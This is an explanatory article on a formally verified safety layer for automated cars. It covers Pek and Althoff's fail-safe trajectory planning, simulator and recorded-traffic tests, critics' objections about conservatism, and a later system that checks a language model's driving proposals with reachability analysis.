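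It finds the escape by convex optimisation. In a convex problem, any solution that is better than all its neighbours is also the best overall, so the solver cannot get stuck on an inferior one. Planning a car's motion around obstacles is not generally a convex problem, but Pek and Althoff turn it into two that are. The program first plans the motion along the lane:

d⁴*s*/d*t*⁴ = *u*(*t*), with *s*(*t*) ≤ *s*_max(*t*)

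Here *s* is the car's position along the lane, *u* is the input the solver computes, and *s*_max is the furthest position at which the car still avoids the predicted area ahead. Using the fourth derivative keeps the acceleration smooth. There are also linear limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

The program then treats the resulting speed *v*(*t*) as known when it solves the sideways problem. If the car points at an angle Δ to the lane, it moves sideways at *v*·sin Δ, which the program replaces with *v*·Δ. At 10 degrees, this changes the result by about 0.5%. The formula for the safe distance still contains the square of the speed, so the program replaces its curve with straight segments that never lie below it. As a result, the car may keep slightly more distance than it needs, but never less.

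The program's speed also depends on how thoroughly it searches. In the BMW runs, it simply chose between braking and swerving. A fuller version that looks for all the corridors open to the car took 177 milliseconds on average in three recorded city scenes.

Part of the gain came from not calculating the ego vehicle's tracking errors, which took up most of the computing time in 2014. The largest sideways error in the table is 0.96 metres. The BMW was 2.17 metres wide, so in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane it had only about 0.67 metres on either side. Pek acknowledges that such deviations could lead to a collision in the worst case.

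Pek also reports preliminary work on a remedy. Using data from the test drives, a student under Pek's supervision built a database of 16,000 one-second motions. Each motion has a controller designed in advance and a bound on how far the car can stray from it. The software joins several motions to approximate an escape manoeuvre. A braking manoeuvre from the test drives remained collision-free after allowing for these bounds. For a swerve, the area the car might cover extended beyond the edge of the road, so the manoeuvre would have failed the basic test.

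Other researchers are trying to compute the reachable sets faster. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on a million examples from NNV, an existing verification program. In simulation, the network took about 0.1 seconds per step, compared with about 10 seconds for NNV. Their safety results matched in all 200 randomly generated scenarios with one or two vehicles.

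But the network's sets were too small. For a single vehicle, they covered on average 98.6% of the positions in NNV's set after one step and 95.1% after five. They are therefore not over-approximations, and the check could miss a collision at a position they leave out. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of such errors.

The gain in speed is also less impressive compared with the 2014 results. If the network's five steps span the one second that Fan and colleagues check ahead, it needs about half a second of computing per second of driving. Althoff and Dolan's program needed 0.56 seconds on a laptop, and its sets were over-approximations.

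### The driving-simulator study

Passengers might dislike a safety layer that interferes with the driving, so Pek also studied how people experience one. In a BMW driving simulator, 31 participants steered a car on a motorway while adaptive cruise control regulated its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Each participant drove five dangerous scenarios twice, once with the safety layer and once without. The order varied, and the scenery changed slightly so that participants would not immediately recognise a repeated scenario. After each drive, they rated how safe and how comfortable they felt on a scale of one to five.

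In all five scenarios, average ratings were at least as high with the safety layer as without it. Each *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the layer had no effect. Pek counted values up to 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Scenario | Feeling of safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes hard | 0.431 | 0.159 |
| A van ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle | 0.019 | 0.001 |
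| A slower car cuts in and brakes | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| A faster car cuts in and accelerates | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The ego vehicle reaches the end of a traffic jam | 0.034 | 0.107 |

By that standard, the layer improved the feeling of safety in four scenarios and comfort in three. The thesis is inconsistent about the traffic jam, describing the safety result as significant in one sentence and reporting no significant results in the next. Running ten tests also makes it more likely that at least one low p-value arises by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.005, and only three results would meet it: comfort in the van scenario, and both safety and comfort when a faster car cuts in.

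A more serious problem is that the two systems had different information. The ordinary cruise control used data about only one vehicle ahead, while the version with the safety layer also received data about other vehicles in the lane and cars cutting in. The strongest results came from scenarios in which this extra information was useful. When the vehicle directly ahead simply braked, which both systems could respond to, neither rating differed significantly between them. Participants may therefore have preferred the better-informed system, whether or not it verified anything. Giving both versions the same data would have separated the effect of verification from that of the extra information.

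The simulator was also static, so when the car braked, participants saw the picture tilt but felt no deceleration, which is a large part of what makes hard braking uncomfortable. Pek cautions against applying the results directly to a system that steers as well as brakes, and no participant experienced swerves like the BMW's.

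## Tests on recorded city traffic and the reception of the 2020 paper

The BMW met only simple situations on the test track, because the researchers could not safely surround it with real traffic. For busy streets, the 2020 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* reports tests that used recorded traffic. According to TUM, the team built a virtual test environment from data it had collected while driving in Munich. According to the publisher's press release, in Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?*, the researchers replayed the recorded traffic to the algorithm, which never produced an unsafe route. Since the safety layer releases only plans that pass the check, this result mainly confirms that the program worked as its designers intended.

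In a comment for the Science Media Centre, Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher at University College London, described two traffic scenes in the article, each with three planners. Pek's thesis covers the same material in more detail and lists videos of the scenes as supplements to the article. It has three scenes: a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian who crosses without looking. Pek chose them because most urban accidents happen at junctions, happen during lane changes or involve pedestrians.

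In each scene, a simulated car receives a new plan every 0.6 seconds, and its fail-safe trajectories last four to six seconds. The other road users follow their recorded tracks, so they cannot react to the simulated car, for example by braking behind it or letting it in.

### A left turn, step by step

The ego vehicle is about to turn left at a junction in Munich and must give way to oncoming vehicles and a cyclist in a cycle lane.

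At first the car's plans pass the check, and it drives towards the junction. At 2.4 seconds a new plan fails because, until the cyclist has definitely passed, the software cannot rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle inside the junction. The car therefore continues with its last verified plan, which ends with a stop. The stop must be before or after the junction, because the invariably safe set excludes standing in the middle of it.

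The planner keeps proposing the turn, but each check fails until 5.4 seconds. By then the cyclist has gone, and the software verifies that the car can clear the junction before any oncoming vehicle could reach it, even one that accelerates as hard as the model allows. The car then turns ahead of the oncoming traffic. It needs no separate instruction to give way, because it can cross only when the software has proved that it will be out of the way in time.

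Part of this proof depends on the traffic rule against following too closely. One of the oncoming drivers could turn right into the same road as the ego vehicle, directly behind it. The software excludes this turn because it would break the rule, but allows for the driver going straight on or turning left.

### The lane change and the pedestrian

In the lane-change scene, the ego vehicle plans to move left, in front of a vehicle approaching from behind. The approaching vehicle does not yet have to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle and could accelerate to the speed limit, which would make the lane change end in a collision. The software still lets the ego vehicle begin, because it has found a fail-safe trajectory that swerves back into the right-hand lane. At the next check, 0.6 seconds later, the gap is still large enough, and the ego vehicle completes the lane change without using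 a fail-safe trajectory. A system that had to prove the whole lane change safe before starting would have stayed in the right-hand lane.

The pedestrian scene is less convincing. A man walks along the pavement looking at his phone and then steps into the road. Under its usual rules, the software would have assumed that he would not cross in front of a car. Pek removed this assumption for the man before he stepped out, so the software predicted that he might cross, and the car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions, but in this test Pek made the decision with access to the recording. The scene shows what the layer can do with a timely warning, but not whether a car could produce that warning itself.

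### Three planners

Pek ran the left turn and the pedestrian scene with three planners. Planner 1 uses optimisation and assumes that other road users will behave in the most likely way. Planner 2 is the same program but ignores other road users. Planner 3 makes the same assumption as planner 1 but picks its plan from a large set of sampled candidates.

The car stayed safe with all three planners. At the junction, the layer stopped the car with every planner. With planner 2, it intervened more often and braked harder, at up to 6 m/s², but the car stood still for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the layer intervened with planners 1 and 3 only until they recognised that the man was crossing. With planner 2, the car kept switching between intended and fail-safe trajectories, but its average speed was nevertheless about 4% higher than with planner 1 (6.36 against 6.09 m/s).

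This is good evidence that the layer does not depend on a sensible planner. It is weaker evidence for Althoff's statement, in TUM's announcement, that the safety module causes no loss of performance. The thesis compares only planners with the layer, so it does not show how quickly planner 1 would have driven without it. Pek refers more carefully to "negligible performance losses".

### An afternoon of commuter traffic

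To find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary driving, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives between BMW sites in Munich and Unterschleißheim on 13 March 2019. The route was 17 km long, with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. A person drove the car, with instructions to drive as normally as possible. Afterwards, the software derived an intended trajectory for each moment by assuming the driver would hold the steering and acceleration constant for six seconds, and checked whether it could find a fail-safe trajectory.

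Pek and Althoff report results from the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes. Of 6,157 checks, 6,056 passed and 101 (1.64%) failed. They examined the failures by hand and judged 47 of them justified.

| Cause of the failure | Failed checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Uncertain measurements | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
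| Priority rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver error | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

At nearly five checks a second, 101 failures add up to about 20 seconds of the drive. The failures were also clustered, with all seven map failures coming from one vehicle that turned into a car park. Because the map ended there, the software treated the vehicle as able to drive anywhere, and the vehicle's predicted occupancy soon covered the ego vehicle's position. This led to the longest unjustified intervention, which would have slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h in 1.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff believe that passengers would not have noticed immediately, but this is firm braking for no visible reason, and a driver close behind would have had to react.

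The division into justified and unjustified failures is debatable. Pek and Althoff count the 18 cases of uncertain measurements as justified because the software has to allow for every possibility the measurements don't rule out. A passenger would see no danger in some of these cases, and if all 18 counted as false alarms, the unjustified share would rise from 53% to 71%. Even the clearly justified failures were not near-accidents. When the pedestrian stepped out, the driver moved slightly into the oncoming lane and drove past, a maneuver the software was not allowed to plan.

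The low rate also depends on how hard the car may brake. Pek and Althoff let both the ego vehicle and other vehicles brake at up to 8 m/s², so when both cars were travelling at 50 km/h, the driver needed a gap of about 4 metres. With the test track's limit of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle, the gap would have been about 16 metres, and the driver would probably have failed the check more often.

The largest group of false alarms is easy to remove by adding right of way to the prediction, as Koschi and Althoff did in 2020. The 14 solver errors are harder to fix because Pek could not establish why the program failed to find an escape in safe situations, though the interface between two programming languages may have been the cause. Harold Thimbleby had complained that the 2020 article contained mathematics but no algorithm, and these errors illustrate his point that turning equations into a working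 program is a large step. The failures were harmless because the car would have fallen back on its previous verified plan. But a programming error could also cause the program to accept an unsafe plan, and Pek acknowledges that nobody has verified the prototype's code against the mathematical model. Under the strictest automotive standard, the finished layer would have to fail less than once in 100 million hours.

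### Is the car too cautious?

Heydecker's main criticism was that the layer is safe "to the point of conservatism". Human drivers anticipate what others will do, whereas the layer accounts for every legal action they might take, so Heydecker expected low speeds and stop-go driving. The method might suit squares where automated vehicles move slowly among pedestrians, or roads reserved for automated vehicles. John McDermid read one of the article's figures as showing the car on a fail-safe path more than half the time. McDermid added that such a car would be a nuisance to other road users and potentially unsafe.

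The figures of more than half the time and 1.64% of checks are far apart, but they describe different things. The scenes in the article last about ten seconds and consist almost entirely of conflicts with other road users, while the commuter drive includes long uneventful stretches. The results also depend on the planner. In Pek's account of planner 1, the checks fail for about three seconds in the left turn and about two in the pedestrian scene. McDermid's description better fits planner 2, which ignores other traffic and so needs constant correction. The human driver, by contrast, was already watching the road and leaving gaps. The interval between checks also affects the figures, since a single failure lasts at least 0.6 seconds in the replayed scenes and about 0.2 seconds in the commuter study.

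An automated car with a good planner would probably fall between these results, but neither test shows where. In the commuter study, the layer never controlled the car. If it had braked, the distances to other vehicles would have changed, and so would the results of later checks. Pek says the next step is closed-loop driving in the city, where the layer's decisions control the car.

Noel Sharkey objected that the researchers had done everything in simulation, while real roads have unpredictable surfaces and unexpected events. This was a fair criticism of the article, but Pek and Althoff separately reported 127 staged experiments with the BMW, which partly answer it because a real car followed the escape manoeuvres. However, no test put a real car under the layer's control in real moving traffic.

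### Would there be fewer accidents?

Pek concludes that the method "can drastically reduce the number of traffic accidents", and Pek and Althoff write that it has the potential to do so. Neither the replayed scenes nor the commuter study measured an accident rate, and the four drives, which totaled 68 km, were far too short to measure one.

Heydecker accepted the claim only in the narrow sense that there would be fewer accidents than if the same automated vehicles drove without the layer. This is plausible, but the size of the reduction would depend on how often the planner makes dangerous plans. The reduction would be enormous with planner 2, but nobody would put that planner on the road. Any collisions that the layer provoked by braking unexpectedly would make the reduction smaller. Sharkey recalled that Google's self-driving cars kept strictly to the law when joining motorways and that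 other cars continually ran into them.

A comparison with human drivers is harder still. *The Key to Self-Driving Safety* (Flannery, 2020) reports on an examination of more than 5,000 crashes by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. The institute estimated that if automated cars took the same risks as people, their better perception would prevent only about a third of crashes, and that to avoid all of them, the cars would have to put safety before efficiency. The estimate supports the idea of a layer that overrules risky plans, but it does not assess any particular system.

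Bryan Reimer of MIT raised a different problem in Inside Science's *Can a New Algorithm Make Self-Driving Cars Safer?* (2020). Many academic papers assume the public will accept driverless cars once they are safer than human drivers. Reimer thought this did not go far enough, because society had not yet answered "how safe is safe enough?"

### Checking a language model's decisions

Althoff's group has since applied the method to a planner that is much harder to trust, a large language model. The system in *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), called SanDRA, describes the traffic in words and prompts the model for the car's three best actions, in order. Each action combines a speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane (stay, move left or move right).

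The software translates each action into a logical formula. "Accelerate", for example, means that the acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² throughout. The software then computes the ego vehicle's reachable set under this formula and removes every state in which the car would overlap with another road user's predicted occupancy. If no states remain at some point in time, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and the software tries the next action. If all three actions fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

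The computed set is an over-approximation, so it may be non-empty even when no safe motion exists. The guarantee still comes from the fail-safe trajectories, which the software computes in parallel.

In one recorded scene, the car approached traffic lights at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, first proposed accelerating into the right-hand lane, but the reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because of the car ahead. Its second proposal, to move right at the same speed, also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed the safety check but failed once Lin and colleagues added German traffic rules, because the car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car therefore made a fail-safe stop.

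Across 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of the model's three proposals was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. The proposals were checked against what the other drivers actually did, which is an easier test than checking them against everything those drivers could legally have done. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, far too long for a decision in traffic, and a smaller model running on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds.

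In a motorway simulation, Lin and colleagues also compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system that uses a language model without formal verification. The table gives the range over three settings with different numbers of lanes and traffic densities. The distances include only runs without a collision.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time steps with a fail-safe action | Distance travelled |
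|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | – | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely prediction | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% | 94–114 m |
| SanDRA, most likely prediction and traffic rules | 97–100% | 25.0–26.1% | 68–84 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 3.8–7.9% | 86–114 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 25.8–26.9% | 70–86 m |

With the same language model and no traffic rules in the check, SanDRA still crashed in about a fifth of runs when it relied on the most likely behaviour of other drivers, but never when it allowed for all legal behaviour. But each version drove only 90 six-second runs, nine minutes in total, with just ten random seeds per setting. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvres, so the test used strong braking in place of a real fail-safe trajectory.

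The results also quantify the caution that Heydecker and McDermid criticised. With set-based prediction alone, the car covered 2 to 16% less distance than with DiLu. With traffic rules as well, it covered 26 to 29% less and spent about a quarter of its time on fail-safe actions. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it first had to brake to create a legal gap. But set-based prediction caused unnecessary braking even without the added rules. One of the German rules forbids abrupt braking without a reason, and SanDRA with set-based prediction alone complied with it in an average of only 14 to 16 of the 30 time steps in a run.
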